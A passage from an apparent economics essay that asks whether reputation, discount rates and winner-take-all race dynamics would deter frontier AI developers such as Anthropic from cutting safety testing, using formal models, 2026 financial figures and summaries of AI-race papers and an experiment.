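In Klein and Leffler's model, a price collapse does no harm if costs fall in proportion. The earlier seller charges $102 for a unit that costs $100 to make carefully and $80 to make carelessly. If all three figures fall by 90%, the premium is 20 cents and cheating saves $2. At a discount rate of 10%, the premium is still just large enough to deter cheating. If only the price falls, from $102 to $101, the seller will cheat.

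Safety work, by contrast, is mostly a cost per model, and so is the delay while a developer finishes its tests. An AI developer will therefore compare what it could save in a year by skipping this work with its total yearly margin, and the condition becomes

total margin per year ≥ (r/q) × saving per year,

where r is again the discount rate and q the yearly chance of discovery. The total margin is the margin per token multiplied by the number of tokens sold, so growing use can make up for a lower price.

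Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens and pays 40 cents to produce them, leaving a margin of 60 cents. If the price and the cost both halve and customers use three times as many tokens, the developer's total margin rises by half. If the price halves but the cost stays at 40 cents, its total margin falls by half, even though it sells three times as much. Rising chip rents therefore matter to a developer's incentives as much as falling token prices do.

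### How much carelessness would Anthropic's profits deter?

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was $9.9 billion annualized. It would lose that much a year if its customers left and it could cut all its costs. If it could cut only the cost of serving customers, it would lose much more, since revenue minus serving costs was $27.8 billion annualized in the first half.

The table below shows the most a developer could save each year by being careless and still be deterred by the threat of losing these profits. It assumes a discount rate of 25%, profits that stay constant forever, and customers who all leave permanently once they discover careless work. In the last column, customers learn about carelessness only from disasters, which happen at the same rates as before: on average, once every 50 years for a careless developer and once every 500 years for a careful one.

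| Yearly profit at stake | One-in-five yearly chance of discovery | Discovery only through disasters |
|---|---|---|
| $27.8 billion | $22.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $9.9 billion | $7.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.07 billion |

The bottom row covers the case where only a tenth of the $9.9 billion depends on a reputation for safety. Many customers might stay with a developer whose model is best at their work, whatever they think of the developer's precautions.

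Developers rarely publish what they could save by cutting safety work, but the cost of a delay gives some idea. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If that growth had come one month later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion lower, which would have cost the company about $1.7 billion at its first-half margin of 85%. This estimate is too high if some of the growth did not depend on new models, and too low if the delay would also have reduced revenue in later quarters.

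A developer that could gain $1.7 billion a year by skipping a month of tests would not skip them if it risked losing $9.9 billion a year in profit and had a one-in-five chance of being caught. That profit could fall by more than three quarters before skipping the tests became worthwhile. But if only disasters could expose the developer, even $9.9 billion a year would be too little to deter it. Skipping tests would also be worthwhile with a one-in-five chance of being caught if only a tenth of the profit depended on safety. For a company as profitable as Anthropic, weak detection and customers' indifference to safety therefore threaten the incentive more than the price cuts of 2026 do.

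OpenAI has no current profit to put into the formula. Its losses may be an investment in future profit, like the newcomer's first-year loss in Shapiro's model, and its investors expect large profits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a discovered safety lapse would destroy a tenth of that value, and the chance of discovery is one in five, carelessness has an expected cost of $25 billion. This is a much stronger deterrent than anything in OpenAI's present accounts, but it depends entirely on profits the company has yet to make.

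### Does the money already spent act as a bond?

Klein and Leffler's bond argument applies to the money a developer spends on training a model, but only while the model still brings in income. A shop sign may bring in income for decades, whereas at Epoch's rates the price of a model's abilities falls by two thirds in the first three months. The bond therefore shrinks quickly, and the developer has to keep renewing it by training new models. Near the end of a model's life, carelessness puts little of that model's income at risk, so only the prospect of selling the next model restrains the developer.

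Computing capacity lasts longer, but other companies can use it. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $10 billion a year for chips. If nobody else wants the chips, losing its customers would cost the developer the full $10 billion a year, so it has a strong reason to keep its customers. If it can rent the chips to another company for $6 billion a year, it would lose only $4 billion. If the market rent has risen to $12 billion, it would make $2 billion.

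In late 2026 the market looked more like the last case. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of this short-term capacity in the third quarter alone. A developer that lost its customers at such a time could probably find other companies to take over its chips, if its contracts allowed this. It could also use the chips for its own research. Its loss would then be closer to the $9.9 billion in the table than to the $27.8 billion.

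Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its $630 billion in computing contracts, so these commitments would become a heavy burden if rents fell. Rents might well fall after a serious accident, especially if it also frightened other developers' customers. A company as large as Anthropic would also lower the market rent by offering so many chips at once. Capacity that seems easy to rent out now may therefore be worth much less when the developer needs to shed it, which makes it a better bond than current rents suggest.

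### Do customers pay for safety?

According to Ramp's figures, Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout 2026. In early September, businesses paid about 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI. Because Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-conscious company, the difference might look like a premium for safety.

But the effective price also depends on which models customers choose, how much stored text they reread and how well the models work. List prices allow a closer comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same main prices for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Woolf considers comparable in performance, so those prices show no safety premium. Anthropic charged twice as much for Opus 5.5 as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later. Woolf rates both highly, but customers may have paid more for Opus 5.5 because they found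 it better at their particular work or were used to Anthropic's tools.

Customers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that they care a lot about a model's price and ability. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that companies were steering employees away from frontier models to save money. He also told Phillips that a new model could move billions of dollars of business spending from one developer to another within a month. Customers may also value safety, but a developer that relied on this would be taking a risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, Anthropic may not expect investors to see those costs as a source of profit.

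These price data cannot separate what customers pay for safety from what they pay for better answers, and some of the qualities that customers value are both. A business that doesn't care whether a developer has tested its model for hidden aims may still pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't delete the business's files. Clearer evidence would come from customers choosing between equally capable models from developers with different safety records, or from a safety lapse that left a model's abilities unchanged. If the developer then had to lower its prices to keep its customers, the reduction would roughly measure what they had been paying for safety.

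## How far ahead do frontier developers look?

The calculations for Anthropic assumed that its profits could last forever and that it discounted them at 25% a year. Some people in the industry expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. Such a change could make a developer's future profits far larger, or it could end the ordinary market in which the developer has to earn its customers' trust.

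### A known last year

If everyone knows when a trust game will end, trust fails in every round. If the game will end in 2030, the developer has no reputational reason to be careful that year, so no one will trust it then, however careful it was in 2029. Its reputation therefore gives it no reason to be careful in 2029 either, and the same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year.

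If everyone knows when the game will end, trust fails today, no matter how patient the developer is. This holds even if the end is as distant as 2130, unless buyers suspect that the developer might be careful whatever its incentives.

An ending at an unknown date does much less damage. The end-of-game hazard, h, is the chance each year that the game stops before the next year begins. The developer collects next year's payoff only if the game continues, so a payoff of 1 next year is worth δ(1 − h) today. Care is then worthwhile when δ(1 − h) ≥ 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.8, trust can survive a hazard of up to 37.5% a year. No year is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no final year to start from. But if everyone agrees on a latest possible date, backward induction can start there, even if the game will probably end sooner.

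### The effective discount rate

Growth in sales works against the hazard, because it makes the future profits that a careless developer could lose larger than today's. If those profits grow at a rate g each year, the developer weighs each year against the one before it by a factor of

D = (1 + g)(1 − h)/(1 + r).

The effective discount rate is 1/D − 1, and it takes the place of r in the earlier formulas for the price premium.

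With r at 10%, h at 30% and no growth, D is about 0.64 and the effective rate is about 57%. A profit of $1 a year, starting next year, is then worth $1.75 today, compared with $10 if the game could never end. The seller who could save $20 by making a $100 product carelessly needs a premium of $11.43 instead of $2.

A hazard of 30% is a strong assumption, since it implies a 51% chance that the game will end within two years. The table shows what milder expectations imply, again with r at 10% and no growth.

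| Even chance that the game ends within | Hazard per year | Effective discount rate | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29.3% | 55.6% | $11.11 |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 26.4% | $5.27 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 17.9% | $3.58 |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 13.9% | $2.78 |

The 25% rate used earlier for Anthropic is therefore close to the rate a developer would use if it thought the game had an even chance of ending within five years. At a 57% rate, with $9.9 billion of yearly profit at stake and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the largest yearly saving that the threat of lost profit could deter a developer from taking falls from $7.9 billion to $3.5 billion. That is still more than the $1.7 billion that Anthropic might gain by skipping a month of tests. If all of the profit depended on the company's reputation for safety, the yearly chance of the game ending would have to reach about 49% before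 skipping the tests became profitable.

### How much does growth help?

With r at 10% and h at 30%, growth of 43% a year cancels the hazard and brings the effective rate back to 10%. Anthropic has grown much faster. According to Kahn, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier.

Growth can't stay above 57% a year forever. If it did, D would be greater than 1 and the value of future profits would be infinite, so no finite gain could tempt the developer to be careless. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of about $32 trillion in four years, roughly the size of the US economy. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline.

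A more realistic case is a developer whose profit doubles every year for three years and then stays level. At the same 30% hazard, each $1 of its present yearly profit brings future profits worth $8.56 today, so three years of rapid growth make up for most of the hazard. Once growth stops, each $1 of yearly profit brings only $1.75 of future value. Yearly profit is eight times larger by then. If the gain from cutting corners has also grown eightfold, the threat of losing future profits is only about a fifth as strong, relative to that gain, as it was at the start.

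Revenue growth can also overstate g, which measures growth only in profit that depends on reputation. Rising computing costs can shrink a developer's profit margin even as its sales grow, as the third-quarter accounts showed.

### What return do investors require?

A company's discount rate, r, depends on the return its investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. The lowest plausible figure is the yield on US government bonds. In mid-October 2026, this was 5.10% for ten-year bonds and 5.43% for thirty-year bonds (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Shareholders want a higher return because they take more risk. Adding a typical premium of six percentage points gives about 11% for an average company. If a young technology company's shares are 50% riskier than average, its r is about 14%.

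Venture capital funds often aim for returns of 25% a year or more. Part of that target makes up for the many start-ups that fail, so a developer that used 25% as its r and then added a hazard of failure would count some of the same risk twice.

The hazard h matters more than the exact value of r. Raising r from 10% to 14% increases the effective rate from 57% to 63%, while keeping r at 10% and raising h from 30% to 40% increases it from 57% to 83%.

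### What might end the game?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has a similar plan. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a bet on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. These timescales are much shorter than most researchers used to expect. In surveys from 2018 and 2022, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to outperform people at every task until around 2060.

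Such a system could end the repeated game by putting one developer so far ahead that customers had no alternative. The developer would still earn profits, but it could no longer lose them by being careless. A government might also take control of the most capable systems, in which case the developer's owners would not profit from its good reputation. A large enough catastrophe might leave no customers at all.

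But a developer could meet its target for an automated researcher without ending the repeated game. If several companies automated their research within a few months of each other, customers could still choose among them, and the profits from being trusted might be larger than before. If a developer thinks it has an even chance of meeting a target 15 months away, and that success would end the game one time in five, the chance of the game ending by then is 10%, a hazard of about 8% a year.

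The hazard may also be much higher in some years than in others. Suppose the game has a 60% chance of ending just after 2028 and no other risk of ending. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of $1 a year is worth about $5 in 2026 and $4 in 2028. If the game continues past that point, the profit is worth $10 again. Reputation therefore protects least just before the dangerous moment, when careful work may matter most.

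Carelessness can raise the hazard. A developer whose carelessness could destroy its own market has a reason to be careful even if nobody can observe its work, but that reason is weaker if the developer expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

### Do interest rates reflect short timelines?

Investors who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save. If they save less, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to attract savings. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore looks for these expectations in interest rates. It considers AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction.

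In the simplest model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and the expected growth of consumption multiplied by a measure of how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living. With impatience of 1% and a multiplier of 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Adding a 10% yearly chance of extinction to the 2% growth case raises the rate to 13%. The chance of extinction works like the hazard h, since both are the chance that a future payment will be worth nothing to the person waiting for it.

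Chow and colleagues present evidence that growth expectations affect interest rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they find that higher long-term real rates tend to come before faster growth. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was unlikely in that time or that markets were badly underestimating it.

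Rates have risen since then but remain far below 13%. In March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin called this within historical norms. He thinks that full automation could speed up growth dramatically in the long run, but that markets do not expect it in the next five or ten years. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that the rate was about 3% by August.

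Even the rise may have little to do with expected growth. Investors told Robertson that heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies was pushing rates up. Firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports a JPMorgan strategist's view that investors may instead be expecting a productivity boom. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, the yield investors expected on ten-year bonds a decade ahead did not fall. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that government deficits, not AI, are keeping long-term yields high. But one week of trading is weak evidence either way, and MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) notes that yields had tumbled during October's sell-off,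 when frightened investors moved their money into government bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the simple theory predicts that they should rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer. They fell mainly around releases after which the expected date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved forward. In a simple model, this would mean the average release reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points.

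It seems odd that impressive new models would make investors expect less change, and other economists have proposed different explanations. Good news about AI could raise tax revenue and so make US government debt safer. Kung and Paron estimate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt, enough to lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If these economists are right, low interest rates don't show that investors expect transformative AI to be far away.

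In Maresca's model, the extra return that shareholders require also rises, from 6% to more than 20%. A developer's own r could therefore rise while government bond yields fell. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI, describes an opposite effect. In it, investors accept high prices for AI shares because the shares would pay off if AI displaced their other income, so AI companies can raise money more cheaply.

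Interest rates cannot show whether investors expect AI to end in disaster or triumph. The earlier version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that extinction and limitless wealth have the same effect on bond prices, because in both cases people stop caring about their investments after a certain date. Some endings would hardly affect the bond market. For example, if a government took over one AI developer, the company's reputation would stop earning money for its owners, but people elsewhere would have no reason to save less.

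### What does Anthropic's share price imply?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*), about 150 times the company's annualized adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. At a discount rate r of 10% and with no risk of losing everything, annual profit would have to grow by 82% a year for five years, to almost $200 billion, and stay there forever to justify that price. With a 30% yearly chance of losing everything, profit would have to more than triple every year for five years, to $4 trillion.

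Few investors can believe in the $4 trillion, so they probably do not expect the company's profits to end soon. But they may expect it to stop needing a good reputation. If Anthropic came to dominate the market, its shareholders would do very well and its customers could no longer punish it. The price includes the value of that outcome, so it is weaker evidence about h than it first seems.

### Whose horizon counts?

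The people who make a company's decisions may leave long before the consequences arrive. If an executive has a 20% chance of leaving each year and gains nothing from the company afterwards, a discount rate r of 10% becomes an effective rate of 37.5%. If the company also faces a 30% annual hazard, the effective rate rises to 96%.

Paying employees partly in shares reduces this problem. Technology companies commonly grant shares that vest over about four years, and their price depends on profits expected long after the employee has left. But the price reflects only what investors know. If careless work has a one-in-five chance of being discovered each year, it has a 41% chance of staying hidden for four years. If only a disaster could reveal it, and a careless developer causes one every 50 years on average, that chance rises to 92%. An executive could therefore sell their shares and leave before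 the carelessness lowers the price.

A stock market listing makes it easier for shareholders to sell. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its listing, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). When it set the price, existing shareholders were offering only 24 million of the 980 million shares then on sale, so hardly any of the money went to them (Anthropic, 2026). The rest gave the company more cash to survive a bad year. But a listed company has to report results every quarter. According to Mowshowitz, even before the listing, Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after the third-quarter results because growth had slowed.

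Anthropic has protected its managers from shareholders who might object to spending on safety. It has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which gains control only once enough founders have left.

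This arrangement replaces the market's expectations with the founders'. Halperin remarks that people in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on a transformation that financial markets do not expect soon. If Anthropic's founders share that belief, they may estimate a higher h than their shareholders do and give less weight to profits in the 2030s. Their special share gives them votes but no claim on profits, so they could sell their other shares and remain in charge. But founders who care about safety for its own sake can use the same votes to accept a costly delay that outside shareholders would reject.

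Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This status allows directors to be patient but doesn't require a specific degree of patience. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it. A lower price would raise the return that new investors require, and therefore the company's r.

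### Long contracts for computing power

Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion. The $475 billion alone is seven times its annualized revenue for the third quarter. As of June 2026, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future service, and many could reduce their use or leave at short notice.

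The company states in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these contracts, which gives it a reason to hurry. If growth slowed, releasing a new model a month early could bring in badly needed money, even if it put later profits at risk. Slower growth would also raise the effective discount rate at the same time. But Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, which would make its income steadier. It also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing, so it could get through several poor quarters without rushing.

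The same contracts can also be evidence of patience. A company would sign up for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power only if it expected several years of large sales, which it could lose through careless work. It would not do so if it expected to cheat its customers and lose them next year.

Several years may still be a short horizon, however. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, runs through 2029 and that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. A developer that expected the decisive stage of AI development to come before 2030 would want just as much computing power, to build the most capable system before its rivals. The contracts are therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects to need many chips for the rest of the decade, but they do not show whether it expects to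 need its customers' trust after that.

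## Does a winner-take-all race make a safety reputation worthless?

So far, we have assumed that a careless developer gains only the money it saves or the revenue it brings forward. But if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system could take the whole market, cutting corners might also help a developer win that market, which could be worth many times as much as a good reputation.

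### The temptation

Suppose that cutting safety saves a developer S and raises its chance of winning a prize W by Δπ. Outsiders discover what it has done with probability q, and the developer then loses V, the value of all the future profit that depends on its reputation. The loss comes a year later, and only if the market still exists, so it counts for δ(1 − h)V today, where h is the yearly chance that the game ends. Cutting safety pays if

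S + Δπ·W > δ(1 − h)·q·V.

If the prize is worth ten times the reputation, V, and carelessness adds five percentage points to the chance of winning it, the temptation is worth half of V even when S is zero. At a discount rate of 10% and with no hazard of the game ending, caution is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is at least 55%. With a hazard of 30%, that threshold rises to 79%. If the hazard is above 45%, even certain discovery would not deter the developer.

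A prize for winning the race also changes the earlier result for Anthropic. Without one, skipping a month of tests would have gained the company about $1.7 billion, against an expected loss of $7.9 billion if outsiders had a one-in-five chance of finding out. On the same assumptions, its reputation is worth about $50 billion. A prize ten times as large would be $500 billion, a third of the company's stock market value in November 2026. With that prize, skipping the tests would pay if it raised the company's chance of winning by as little as 1.3 percentage points.

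### Can a careless winner keep the prize?

A developer with the best model still has to persuade businesses and governments to use it, and they may refuse if they learn that it cut corners on safety. Suppose a careful developer has a 25% chance of winning a prize worth W and a careless one has a 30% chance, but the careless one loses the whole prize if it is found out, which happens with probability q. The careful developer's expected winnings are 0.25W, and the careless one's are 0.30(1 − q)W. Being careful is the better choice if q is above one in six, even for a developer with no other profit to lose. If a careless developer would lose only half the prize, q has to be above one in three.

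This protection is weakest against carelessness by developers that are behind. If carelessness would double a developer's chance of winning from 5% to 10%, only a chance of discovery above one half would deter the developer. The protection disappears if the winner gets so far ahead that customers have nowhere else to go.

An unsafe system could ruin the winner even if nobody discovers how the winner built it. If the careless developer's system has a one-in-five chance of failing so badly that the prize is worthless, the developer's expected winnings fall to 0.24W and caution is again the better choice. But this risk encourages caution only if caution would avoid the disaster. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between the United States and China in which a catastrophe hurts both countries, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when each country compares going first with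 letting the other go first.

Finally, second place may be worth a lot, and a developer's temptation depends on how much more first place is worth. With a hazard of 30% and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the threat of losing V can outweigh a five-percentage-point gain in the chance of winning only if that difference is below about 2.5V. If first place is worth 10V, second place must be worth more than about 7.5V.

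### How much safety would racing teams give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has an ability x, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing, so when e is low, losing to a team that succeeds is worth almost as much as winning.

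Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so it gains ε·s·e/µ. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

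s = µ/(e·n).

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
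| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, with one exception. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals, so more teams can make the race safer if ability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

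Information about rivals' ability is dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When everyone's ability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in ability. With no lead, it takes no precautions.

### Is it dangerous to know how close a rival is?

In this model the highest score always wins, so the smallest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, controls how much a small lead matters. If two countries are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, and to 88% when m is 20. The five-point gain in the example above therefore corresponds to a small cut in safety in a race that luck largely decides.

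Luck partly reverses the earlier result about information. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart in ability and harder if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing everyone's abilities makes the race safer overall unless decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. AI developers' abilities are partly public, since they can test one another's released models but not the ones still in training.

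Information can also help when rivals can react to each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two firms that want only profit would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

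When the two firms are level, they both pause if they are slightly beyond the safe point but race if they are far beyond it. One reason to race is that each further step beyond that point adds less risk than the last. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), endless racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high, and the firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities. A firm that pauses needs to see that its rival has paused too. Openness doesn't help in this way when each firm decides only once, because neither can respond to what it sees.

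### More firms, or fewer?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

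When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but safer when there are few, because a firm under less pressure spends more of the extra money on safety.

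*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It assumes that catastrophe strikes everyone if an unsafe activity goes beyond some unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A regulator therefore can't conclude from theory alone that merging AI developers would make them more careful. The case for merging is strongest if the developers would otherwise spend the same total resources more hurriedly.

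Competition can even make firms too slow to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability before the firm withdraws it. A firm that released a safe product early keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters.

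Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, L is 4.5, and testing would reveal every fault. Releasing a product immediately loses 0.1 on average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1. If there is a 72% chance that both firms' products are safe and the next period counts 0.9 times as much as this one, the advantage of going first is worth 0.9 × 0.72 × (k − 0.5). With k at 70%, this is 0.13, which exceeds the 0.1 loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each then expects to earn 0.35, but would expect to earn 0.40 if both waited.

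With k at 60%, the advantage is only 0.065. A firm would not release early alone, but it would if it expected its rival to, because the two would then share the market and the initial loss. Each firm's fear that the other will release early is therefore enough to start the race. With k at 55%, both firms wait.

Firms can also wait too long to release when their own tests are poor and the two products tend to have the same faults. Each firm can then learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's, so one or both may hold back even when they would earn more in total if both went ahead. When the chance of an unsafe product is low, the firms rush to release. As it rises, they delay too much, until the risk is so high that waiting is best for both.

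### Where reputation would enter these models

None of these race models includes customers who judge a developer by its past conduct. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each competitor chooses its safety level only once, so it has no later sales to protect. Tsoy models everyday errors and explicitly assumes that the developer suffers no direct loss of reputation. The model by Choi et al. comes closer because an unsafe product loses its market, but its maker otherwise pays only the liability L.

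The model could include reputation by counting lost trust as part of L. In the example with k at 70%, raising L from 4.5 to above 5.3 makes both firms wait, whatever each expects the other to do. A loss of reputation worth more than 0.8 of one period's monopoly profit would therefore stop the race. Reputation would have much less effect if k were close to 100%, or if customers who left one unsafe product still bought the same company's next one.

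A developer may also want a reputation among its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all can end up better off. A record of keeping costly safety promises could make such a commitment believable. This benefit would exist even if no customer cared about safety, but rivals would need some way to check that the firm had slowed down.

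### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant represented a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with an 80% chance of another round after the fifth and each later one, for an expected total of nine.

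In each round the two players divided a benefit of 4 points in proportion to their progress, and a player who chose safely lost 1 point. Two safe players therefore got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one chose safely, that player got 0.6 and the other got 2.4. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Unsafe choices could make the winner lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind ran no such risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would expect 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But the temptation to choose unsafe was extreme, because a single unsafe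 choice against a rival who always chose safe would give a half-step lead, which was enough to win the whole 100-point prize. In the 60% group, a player who did this would expect a total of 103 points.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The 60% and 90% groups were practically the same (0.03 standard deviations apart), although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90%. Their other prediction, that people more willing to gamble would be less safe, also failed.

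The main findings come from unplanned analyses, in which the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one, depending on the statistical model. The planned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gave a ratio of only 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which could explain the higher ratios.

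The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was barely significant, and it disappeared in a similar analysis that left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction.

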